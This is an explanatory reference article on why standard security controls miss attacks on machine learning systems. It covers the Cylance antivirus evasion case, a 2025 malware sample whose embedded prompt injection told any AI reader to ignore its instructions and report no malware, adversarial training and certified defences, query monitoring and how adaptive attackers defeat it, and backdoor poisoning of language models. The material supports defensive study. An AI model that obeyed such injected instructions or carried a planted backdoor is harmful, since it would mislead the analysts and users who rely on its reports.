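# Gaps in security controls against attacks on machine learning systems

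## Security controls, control catalogues and attacks on machine learning

A security control is a safeguard that an organisation uses to protect its information and the systems that hold it. Passwords, locked server rooms, activity logs and staff training are all controls. Security specialists say that controls protect three properties: confidentiality (only the right people can read the information), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (it is there when someone needs it).

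Most organisations select their security controls from published catalogues written mainly for conventional software, in which a programmer writes the rules. A machine learning system learns its behaviour from data, which exposes it to attacks that many established controls neither prevent nor detect. Researchers and standards bodies have spent several years working out which controls are inadequate and why.

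### Controls, catalogues, baselines and overlays

Controls differ in when they act. A preventive control is meant to stop an attack from succeeding, such as a one-time code that a bank requires before a customer can access an account online. A detective control reveals an attack that is under way or already over, such as an alert from the bank's software about a login from a country the customer has never visited. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), an international catalogue usually cited as ISO/IEC 27002, uses the same two types. The audit firm Schellman counts 93 controls in the catalogue and notes that it also has a corrective type, for measures that act after the event, such as restoring a backup.

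The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the American counterpart, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. Its controls fall into twenty families, including access control, audit, personnel security, physical protection and the supply chain. Federal agencies must implement a minimum set of these controls, but the catalogue is voluntary for everyone else.

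That minimum depends on the system. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) contains three security baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. An agency rates the harm that losing confidentiality, integrity and availability would each cause, and the highest of the three ratings determines the baseline. For example, if a model screens benefit claims for fraud, a data leak might cause moderate harm, an outage little harm and corrupted results great harm, so the system would get the high baseline. The agency then tailors the baseline by removing, adding or adjusting controls, and records its reasons.

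Some controls in the catalogue belong to no baseline, so an organisation has them only if it chooses to add them. NIST states that the baselines assume that information stays useful for days or weeks, that systems have several users, sit on networks and serve general purposes, and that the organisation has the staff and money to implement the controls. The baselines do not cover threats from insiders or from advanced persistent intruders (skilled attackers who work over a long period), which probably call for extra controls. Neither the stated assumptions nor the excluded threats concern components that have learned their behaviour from data.

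An overlay is a set of additions and adjustments that adapts a control catalogue or baseline to a class of systems that departs from the assumptions, or to a particular technology or threat that needs its own controls. NIST cites its overlay for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, as an example. A single unusual system does not justify an overlay, since tailoring already covers it. Machine learning systems are a natural candidate because they are numerous and share the same unusual features.

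### Learned weaknesses and coding errors

An attacker can compromise a machine learning system through an ordinary software flaw. For example, a library for reading image files may have a memory error that lets an intruder run code on the server by submitting a crafted image. The library may be part of a machine learning toolkit, but its maintainers can still correct the faulty line and publish an update, and the flaw gets an entry in the public database of known vulnerabilities. A machine learning vulnerability, by contrast, comes from how a model learns from data or responds to inputs, and there may be no faulty line to correct.

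*Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) presents a taxonomy of attacks and defences that covers both conventional threats and those specific to machine learning. Both kinds can lead to the same loss. An owner can lose a model because a thief breaks into a server and copies the file, or because someone sends the model enough queries to rebuild it from the answers. Encrypting the file and restricting access to it are sound defences against the thief, but they don't stop the person sending queries, who may well be a paying customer.

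In July 2022 a workshop of security practitioners, machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials tried to pin down the differences. Its report, by Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, lists four:

- The weakness arises from the interaction of training data and training algorithm, so developers often cannot predict it before they have trained the model, and they cannot test every input that a user might send.
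- A "patch" may mean retraining, which can be expensive, can make the model worse at its ordinary job, and is sometimes not feasible.
- Weaknesses can be short-lived or local. A company that retrains constantly, or runs slightly different copies of a model on many devices, may find that neither an attack nor a fix carries over from one version to another.
- It is often unclear what counts as a vulnerability. Sunglasses make a face harder to recognise, and most people who wear them are not attacking anything.

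The point about patching matters most in practice. If nobody can fully remove a weakness, the system's owner is more likely to knowingly keep running the flawed system and try to limit the damage. Meanwhile, SP 800-53 continues to develop around weaknesses that can be patched. NIST (2025) describes the August 2025 release as focused on the security and reliability of software updates and patches, and the release left the baselines unchanged.

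It is debatable how far all this sets machine learning apart. Musser and colleagues also point out that people have tried to evade spam filters for decades and that standard risk frameworks are general enough to cover new kinds of vulnerability, so they advise extending existing practice. Kawamoto and colleagues sound more pessimistic. They write that several established standards, including the ISO 27000 series and NIST's guide to risk assessment, have not addressed security specific to machine learning. The two positions are compatible. A general framework requires an organisation to identify its risks and choose controls for them, but an organisation can follow it faithfully and still find no suitable control.

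### The main classes of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), a NIST taxonomy, is the usual reference for naming these attacks. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, but not break-ins to the underlying computers, which conventional cybersecurity taxonomies cover.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a deployed model gives the wrong answer, often with a change too small for a person to notice. In a poisoning attack, which happens earlier, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the resulting model misbehaves. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For a backdoor attack, the attacker usually needs to influence both the training data and the later inputs.

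Privacy attacks reveal information about a model's training data, such as whether a certain person's record was in it or what the record contained. Model extraction reproduces a model's behaviour or parameters from its answers to queries. Vassilev and colleagues also classify model extraction as a privacy attack, although it exposes the owner's model rather than anyone's personal data.

Prompt injection is text that a language model follows as an instruction against the intent of its operator or user. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, email or web page that the model reads during a task. The NIST taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy because the harm depends on the injected instructions and on what the model can access.

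Several of these attacks need very little access. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker can attempt some forms of evasion, and many of the privacy attacks, just by sending queries and reading the replies through the interface that the owner provides for normal use. A control that separates authorised users from intruders can work as intended and still fail to stop such an attack, because the attacker is an authorised user.

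Defences for machine learning also have a weaker theoretical foundation than those in some other areas of security. Cryptographers can prove that certain schemes are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, and theorists have begun to publish limits on what common defences can achieve. Developers mostly adopt a defence because it appears to work, and a new attack technique may defeat it.

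### Three kinds of deficit

"The catalogue has a gap" can mean different things. The following distinction is this reference's own, not NIST's or ISO's.

1. No control exists. A catalogue might, for instance, contain no measure for examining a finished model for a backdoor.
2. A control exists but checks the wrong property. A digital fingerprint of a training file confirms that nobody has changed the file since its owner took the fingerprint, which is no help if the poisoned examples were already in it.
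3. A suitable control exists but its effectiveness is unproven. A filter that looks for injected instructions in incoming email is in the right place, yet its owner may have no good evidence of how often a determined attacker gets past it.

Each kind of gap needs a different remedy. Where no control exists, someone has to devise one and add it to a catalogue or overlay. A control that checks the wrong property needs a different measurement, since using the old one more diligently will not help. An unproven control needs a test. ISO/IEC allows for this last problem by noting in its definition of a control that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect.

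These deficits are hard to tell apart in practice, mostly because catalogues contain very general controls. For example, a requirement that organisations monitor their systems could be read as covering queries to a model, in which case the deficit lies in how organisations carry out the control. On a stricter reading, the catalogue has no control for monitoring queries. The choice of reading affects any count of coverage, which is the share of listed threats for which a catalogue names at least one relevant control. The mappings that MITRE (a non-profit research organisation) and NIST have made between attacks and controls also depend on this choice. Coverage doesn't measure the other two deficits, since a control that checks the wrong property can count as much as one that works.

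### What organisations have in place

The best-known early evidence on practice comes from a Microsoft team's interviews at 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). The team chose organisations whose investment in machine learning was relatively mature, and all 28 knew the standard process for building secure conventional software. At each, the team interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. In some smaller organisations, one person held both roles.

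Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, a figure that seems to include three abstaining government bodies as lacking the tools.) Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Asked which single attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and six chose model stealing. Only two chose evasion, which had been widely studied by academics. The votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

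The interviews also revealed one reason so few organisations had looked for controls. Many security analysts assumed that because large companies published the popular toolkits for building models, the toolkits were already hardened against such attacks. Some cloud customers expected their provider to handle them.

Many of the gaps that Siva Kumar and colleagues found were in detecting attacks. Security analysts had no operational insight into machine learning environments, so they could trace a suspicious process on a server but had no similar way to investigate a model. The researchers recommended that developers run the attacks they most fear against their own systems and check that the resulting log entries can be traced back to the attack. The team also asked for incident response plans, methods of investigating a compromised model, and a shared repository of attacks. MITRE ATLAS, a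 public knowledge base of techniques used against AI systems, has since provided such a repository.

The sample cannot represent industry as a whole, because it covered only 28 organisations, included no startups and came mostly from organisations with headquarters in the United States or Europe. However, ten of the organisations were cybersecurity firms, which should be better prepared than average, so industry as a whole was probably no better prepared in 2020. The interviews covered what people feared and what they lacked, but not how many attacks had occurred. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, partly to fill this gap, and noted that little was known about how often such attacks occur outside the laboratory.

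Recent surveys are larger, but their sponsors have a stronger interest in the results. The closest successor to the 2020 study is *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) from HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products. HiddenLayer reports that encryption, governance and secure deployment are becoming common, while visibility into running systems, adversarial testing and AI-specific incident response remain uneven. The size of the survey is uncertain, since the company's page puts it at more than 500 security professionals and Business Journal Daily's *AI Security Company Releases 2026 Threat Report* (2026) at 250 IT and security leaders. Another vendor survey, Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), found that 15 per cent of respondents had experienced a security incident involving generative AI in the past year, most often prompt injection, leaked data or biased output,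 though biased output need not involve an attacker.

A company that sells monitoring has an interest in finding that its customers lack it, so these results are weaker evidence than their sample sizes suggest. None of the surveys repeats the 2020 questions, so they cannot measure a trend since then. A survey of 536 respondents by the training organisation SANS Institute (2026) also found governance lagging behind adoption, but it asked mainly about security teams' own use of AI. Still, the items that HiddenLayer calls uneven are close to those that the Microsoft team found missing six years earlier. The measures that have spread most, such as encryption, are those that organisations could adopt from conventional security with little change.

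## Inputs altered to fool a malware scanner

Few of the organisations in Microsoft's interviews saw evasion as their worst threat. A year before the interviews were published, two researchers in Sydney had used evasion to get known malware past a commercial antivirus product. The product relied on machine learning to recognise malware, so the model they attacked was also the security control that should have detected the attack.

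### The Cylance case

Conventional antivirus software compares files with signatures, which are patterns taken from malware that analysts have already studied, so it tends to miss new malware. Cylance, which BlackBerry had recently bought, sold a product called CylancePROTECT that relied mainly on a neural network instead. The network, trained on about a billion malicious and harmless files, scored each new file from −1 (malicious) to 1 (harmless).

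In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber describe buying a copy of Cylance's malware scanner and studying how it scored files. The product had a list of exceptions for some legitimate programs, and they guessed that Cylance had added it because the scanner's neural network kept mistaking those programs for malware. They suspected that the network had also become biased towards anything resembling the programs on the list. To test this, they added harmless content from one of those programs to known malware without changing the malicious code.

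Altered versions of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 all passed the scanner. In a larger set of 384 malicious files, about 84 per cent passed and the average score rose from −0.92 to 0.63, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). A refined version of the method raised the share to 88.54 per cent. The researchers also ran altered files on a virtual machine protected by the product, which did not stop them even once they began to do harm.

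Ashkenazy did not contact Cylance before going to the press. BlackBerry (2019) replied that the technique got around one component in certain circumstances and was "not a universal bypass as reported". The company added checks for tampering to the software that extracts a file's features, adjusted the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The patch went out automatically on 21 July 2019, three days after the disclosure.

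The researchers and Cylance never agreed on how serious the flaw was. The CERT Coordination Center's public notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives the researchers' success rate as about 85 per cent and the rate in Cylance's internal tests as 50 per cent. According to the notice, an attacker would need little effort in either case.

The repair's effectiveness is also hard to judge. At the vendor's request, the testing company SE Labs altered a fresh collection of malware using the researchers' technique and some others. BlackBerry (2019) announced that the updated product had caught every variation, which is good evidence that the update works against the techniques SE Labs tried. However, Skylight Cyber wrote in September that the home edition was still vulnerable and that it had been unable to check the business edition. The CERT Coordination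 Center's analysts wrote that "we do not expect an easy solution", because attackers could almost certainly still tamper with the remaining features enough to fool the product. They based this mostly on experience with image recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make tampering harder.

Ashkenazy also expected the repair to be difficult, because if the bias had prevented false alarms on legitimate programs, removing it could bring those alarms back. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, thought retraining would not take long, but he conceded that the model might have given too much weight to signs of a good file.

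### A malware sample that addressed AI tools

Some analysts now use a large language model to read suspicious files and explain what the code does, so malware authors can try to fool that model too. In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a file to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware. *In the Wild* (2025), by the security company Check Point Research, reports that the file contained a prompt injection, a passage in plain English that told any AI model reading the code to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware.

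The attempt failed against both OpenAI models that Check Point tested, o3 and GPT-4.1, which carried on with their original task. The file looked like a prototype, since it set up resources it never used and printed the data it collected to the screen instead of sending it anywhere. Eli Smadja, a research manager at Check Point, called the sample naive in a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, but expected attackers' methods to improve.

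Two models resisted one clumsy message, but this is weak evidence of how such tools would perform against a skilled attacker. An attack could also do more harm than it could with Cylance. Check Point notes that some analysts let the language model run commands on a computer while it investigates, so an attacker who took control of the model could do more than hide a file.

### Why established controls miss evasion

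The altered files evade two standard controls that seem suited to stopping them. One is input validation, which checks that an input has the form a program expects, such as a date in a date field. It is a good defence against attacks that depend on malformed input, such as a crafted image that exploits a memory error, but the altered files must be well formed to work. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) points out that this is the main difference between altering malware and altering an image, because an attacker can add noise to any pixel, but an altered program must still run and do the same thing.

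This restricts attackers less than one might hope. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) explain in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* that the Windows program format has redundant areas, so an attacker can change a file considerably without affecting what it does. This partly answers the question that the CERT Coordination Center left open in 2019. A stricter validator could reject every file with unusual extra content, but it would also reject some legitimate software.

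The other control is malicious-code protection, which in practice means installing a scanner and keeping it up to date. Cylance's customers had done that. The scanner, a detective control, scored the altered file as harmless and raised no alert. The log would have shown an ordinary file with a good score, and an auditor would have found the control in place and running.

Both controls would count towards coverage, but they have different weaknesses. Input validation tests whether a file is well formed, not whether a small change has misled the model. The scanner does test for that, but its effectiveness against someone who has studied it is unproven.

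A second, different detector may catch what the first one misses. The CERT Coordination Center therefore advised organisations to scan downloads at the network or mail server as well, and developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. A signature might well have worked in this case, because the researchers had left the malicious code untouched and a pattern taken from it should still have matched. Permeh told Vice that the product did contain signatures and rules, but that the machine learning took precedence.

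Scanners are now commonly described as having several layers. According to Ponte and colleagues, a file is typically first checked against signatures, which takes hundredths of a second, then examined by a model without being run, and finally run in an isolated environment where another model analyzes its behavior, which can take several seconds. To save time, the second layer passes on only the files it classifies with low confidence. An attacker can therefore avoid the third layer by getting the second to classify a file as harmless with high confidence.

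Vendors keep the details of their products secret, so Ponte and colleagues built their own layered scanner to test this. Attackers who knew more about the system evaded it more often. Layers help, but the filtering usually used to save computing time removes some of the benefit by making evasion easier. Training the later layers on fewer files weakened them further.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to make the model itself harder to fool, whereas adding layers leaves the vulnerable model unchanged. During training, developers search for altered inputs that the model gets wrong, label them correctly, and add them to the training data. They repeat this as the model changes because each new version has different weaknesses.

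Most of the evidence comes from image recognition. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same set of attacks. The attacks may change each colour value in an image by at most 8 steps out of 255 for the CIFAR datasets of tiny pictures, and by at most 4 for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under these attacks. The table gives the most robust model for each dataset, with the best ordinary model for comparison.

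| Dataset | Most robust model, under attack | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the best defended model gets about a quarter of the images wrong under attack. It would have misclassified about 6 per cent anyway, so the attacks account for the other 18 percentage points. The defence also lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. The gap in the last two columns is partly due to the ordinary models' better designs, but Bunzel found that even compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, adversarially trained models lose on average 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A company that uses such a model gets this lower accuracy on inputs that no attacker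 has touched, which are the vast majority.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites experiments in which robustness on CIFAR-10 rose with model size and the amount of training data, but levelled off near 90 per cent, partly because some of the altered images fool people too. The figures also measure robustness only against the attacks in the test, and researchers have broken many defences that had looked sound.

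None of these percentages carries over to malware, where an attacker can add megabytes of content to a file instead of slightly changing the pixels of an image. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 malware detectors on the same files and compared them under attacks that ranged from a few altered bytes to very large additions. Detectors that used features chosen by experts generally resisted the attacks better than deep networks that learn directly from a file's raw bytes. But expert features don't guarantee resistance. Cylance's network also relied on extracted features, about 7,000 per file, and some turned out to be easy to manipulate.

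### Randomised smoothing

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing offers proof, within limits, that a model will withstand future attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to build a second, "smoothed" classifier around any existing one. Given an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ.

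If the original classifier gives the top answer for at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than one half, then no change to the image smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

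The proof works because changing an image by a small amount d shifts its cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, leaving a heavy overlap with the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the top answer's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of size 0.3 can reduce the share from 0.9 to about 0.75, still a clear majority. At a change of size 0.64, the worst-case share reaches one half and the guarantee ends. The proof requires no assumptions about how the original classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size.

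The size of a change is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1). A radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 163 steps out of 255 to a single value, 16 steps to each of 100 values, or 5 steps to each of 1,000. The attacker can change any values using any method, including future ones.

But changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by a single step, which nobody would notice, gives a length of about 1.5, well outside the radius. Such a change won't necessarily fool the classifier, but the guarantee does not rule it out. Rotating a picture or shifting its colours can also fall outside the guarantee, because the change can have a large Euclidean length even when the subject remains obvious to a person. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same. If the smoothed classifier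 mistakes a harmful image for a harmless one, it will make the same mistake throughout the radius.

Developers cannot compute p exactly in practice, so they estimate a lower bound by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which kept the chance of a false certificate to at most 0.1 per cent but took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. Classifying a picture from 100 copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds. The smoothed classifier gives no answer when the vote is too close, and an attacker may be able to cause this deliberately. An organisation therefore needs a rule for unanswered cases, since letting them all through would undo the protection.

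Accuracy also falls. On ImageNet, one classifier got 67 per cent of test images right without an attack, but only 49 per cent of test images were both correctly classified and certified to a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3.0, the certified share was 12 per cent. Adding more noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image.

Program files need a different kind of provable defense, because even a small change to a byte's value can turn it into a different instruction. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues describe one method that splits a file into pieces of fixed size, classifies each piece separately and takes a majority vote. If the winning side has a large enough lead, a limited alteration provably cannot reverse the result. The guarantee does not cover larger alterations, however. The Cylance researchers succeeded by adding material, and an attacker who can add enough harmless pieces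 may be able to outvote the malicious ones.

### Monitoring for near-identical queries

An attacker without a copy of the model usually has to find a successful alteration by trial and error, submitting slightly different versions of one input and comparing the answers. Each query looks innocent by itself, so *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting the series instead, which requires the system to keep a record of past queries. Validation and scanning normally check one input at a time, so this is a new kind of detective control for most organisations.

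The original scheme compared queries within each user's account and banned accounts that sent too many similar ones, but an attacker could avoid this by opening more accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a system that compares queries across all users. The system reduces each image to a compact fingerprint and rejects the query if the fingerprint is too similar to a stored one. In tests, it often detected an attack after a handful of queries, when the attack would have needed several thousand to succeed. Other researchers have adapted the idea to malware classifiers in industrial equipment.

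Setting the threshold for "too alike" is difficult because honest users also send similar inputs, such as several photographs of the same object. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on how many attacks a general class of these systems can detect at a given rate of false alarms. Even a low rate of false alarms can produce many alerts on a busy service.

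The early results have not held up. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found that attackers who adapt to the defence could raise their success rate from almost zero to almost 100 per cent against four stateful defences, including Blacklight.

Query monitoring may still catch careless attackers, but only if their queries reach the defender. Ashkenazy and Zini had bought the scanner and could test altered files on their own computers, so a monitor on the vendor's servers would probably have recorded nothing.

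## Poisoned training data that passes integrity checks

The Cylance researchers attacked a finished product, whereas poisoning happens while a developer is still collecting training data. Large language models are exposed to it because pretraining, the long first stage of their training, uses text from the public web, including blogs and personal sites that anyone can write. Until recently, researchers assumed that poisoning a large model would take an impractical amount of text.

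### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

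The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can be measured only after later training has taught the model to refuse them. They gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

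The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and perplexity rose by more than 200. It did not work at any size with 100 documents. The attack was about equally effective on the largest and smallest models, although 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest's. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controls 0.1 per cent of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

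The team also fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and varied the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the fine-tuning data.

It remains unclear whether the result holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviour. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety training or insert flaws into code than ones that produce gibberish. The company also argues that the finding helps attackers less than it seems to, because their main difficulty was always getting text into the training data at all. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer. But access may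 not be so hard to get, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of one common training set.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through post-training, which includes fine-tuning it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not persist through this stage. A different backdoor, which made a partly trained model switch from English to German, also weakened slowly when the team continued pretraining on clean text. They acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished assistant.

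Backdoors planted after pretraining seem to last longer. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic experiment, found that they persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that when poisoning had reduced a model's ordinary performance, reinforcement learning (training by reward) could restore it without weakening the backdoor. An organisation that fine-tunes on examples from outside contractors, or downloads a model that a stranger has fine-tuned, therefore has more reason to worry than the pretraining result alone would suggest.

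*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines models of 1 to 24 billion parameters with pretraining backdoors that make them switch language when given a trigger. It confirms that such backdoors can be planted in models larger than the 13-billion-parameter ones tested in 2025. But it focuses on how the trigger works inside the model, so it does not settle whether 250 documents would still be enough.

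### What integrity controls check

Organisations usually protect stored data with hashes (digital fingerprints of files), digital signatures, which also show who approved a file, and limits on who can edit the data.

Hashes, signatures and access controls protect data only once the developer has it. Suppose an attacker with no access to the developer's systems publishes 250 poisoned pages, and the developer's crawler copies them unchanged. The developer computes hashes of the copies, signs the dataset and stores it where only a few employees can change it. Every later check correctly passes, because nobody has altered the data since collection.

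These controls show that the data is unchanged, not that it is harmless. They still help against an intruder or employee who edits the stored dataset. They also help when a publisher distributes a dataset as a list of web addresses, because a hash recorded with each address will reveal whether the page has changed since the hash was made.

A valid signature shows that a model file came from its publisher, but the publisher may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data. Scanning the file for malware won't detect a backdoor learned from that data either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanners look for malicious code, whereas a learned backdoor is part of the model's weights (its parameters).

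### Reading a random sample

Nor would it help much to have people read a sample of the data. Suppose a developer has collected 100 million documents, an illustrative figure, and 250 of them are poisoned. If reviewers read n documents chosen at random, the chance that they see at least one poisoned document is approximately

1 − (1 − n/100,000,000)²⁵⁰

For a sample of 10,000 documents, the chance is 1 − 0.9999²⁵⁰, or about 2.5 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the reviewers would have to read about 1.2 million documents. At one minute each, that would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

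The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every poisoned document they read. If they recognise only half, they need a sample of about 2.4 million documents. The sample must also grow with the dataset, because the attacker's 250 documents become a smaller share of it as the developer adds clean text. A dataset of a billion documents would require a sample of about 12 million.

Finding one poisoned document still leaves the other 249 in place. In the 2025 experiment, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, so the developer might hope to stop it by removing 150. The developer would have to read about 60 million documents to find that many by random reading alone. In practice, a reviewer who noticed a strange phrase could search the whole dataset for it, so the first discovery is far more valuable than the rest.

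### Provenance records and data filters

A provenance record shows where a document came from, when the developer collected it and how they processed it. These records can greatly reduce the number of documents reviewers need to read. If all 250 poisoned documents came from a known group of a million pages that anyone can edit, reviewers could reach the same 95 per cent chance by reading about 12,000 pages from that group. This works only if reviewers choose the right group, and a page from a reputable site may still be poisoned, as the Wikipedia estimate suggests.

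Provenance records are probably most useful after someone has found a backdoor. The developer can use them to trace the poisoned documents to their source, remove all other data from that source, and identify which models were trained on the data and need retraining.

A data filter avoids the sampling problem by examining every document automatically, but it can also flag harmless ones. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless documents would flag about a million out of 100 million. Nobody could review them all, but the developer might be able to discard them, since losing 1 per cent of the text may not matter much. However, filters flag unusual text, so discarding what they flag would disproportionately remove some valuable material, such as code or writing in rare languages.

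A filter also gives less protection if the attacker expects it. If it catches 90 per cent of poisoned documents, 25 out of 250 will get through, which is well below the number that worked in the experiment. But an attacker who knows the rate can publish 2,500 so that about 250 get through. That is more work, but 2,500 is still far fewer than the 155,000 that the old assumption implied.

Gibberish should be fairly easy to filter. Text that switches into fluent German is less obviously wrong, and an example in which an assistant answers a question helpfully may look normal. Souly and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which researchers made a model learn responses to certain prompts without including those prompts and responses in the training data, so searching the data for the trigger would find nothing.

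Anthropic regards poisoning as somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This advantage belongs mainly to the developer. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out that someone who downloads a model from a public repository typically cannot inspect the training data or compare the model with the original weights. Such a user has to test the model itself.

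### Behavioural tests before release

Ordinary tests of a model's abilities are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured this on about 800 deliberately backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5 per cent of that of clean models. Scores on one test, which measures truthfulness, changed by up to 10 per cent, and Hughes and colleagues suggest using such a change as a warning sign. But they compared each model with a clean copy trained in the same way, which most users don't have.

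A tester can also try to guess the trigger, but the main obstacle is the number of possibilities. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences. Hughes and colleagues tested the planted trigger alongside about 24,000 single tokens and ranked them all by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

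A real tester should expect worse results, because the researchers put the true trigger on the list and tested each candidate in the position the attacker had used in training. False alarms were still common in some models. In one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of random tokens made it label harmful requests as safe, so ranking first did little to distinguish the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false candidates by also measuring how a token affected the parts of the model responsible for the behaviour. They also tried automated searches that adjust an input step by step towards the unwanted behaviour, but these never found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

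A trigger can be a topic rather than a phrase. In one group of ToxScreen models, any discussion of a certain public figure triggered negative remarks about him. At each model size, the strongest version of this backdoor worked between 55 and 100 per cent of the time, and there was no inserted phrase for a token search to find. *Lethe* (2025) describes triggers based on writing style or sentence structure, as well as backdoors that need several triggers at once. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers have also spread a trigger across a conversation and used fine-tuning itself as the trigger.

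For agents, the trigger could also be the name of a connected tool or the text of an email. Matsuoka (2026) therefore argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave when it has tools and a memory. An organisation would have to repeat its tests in the system where it plans to use the model.

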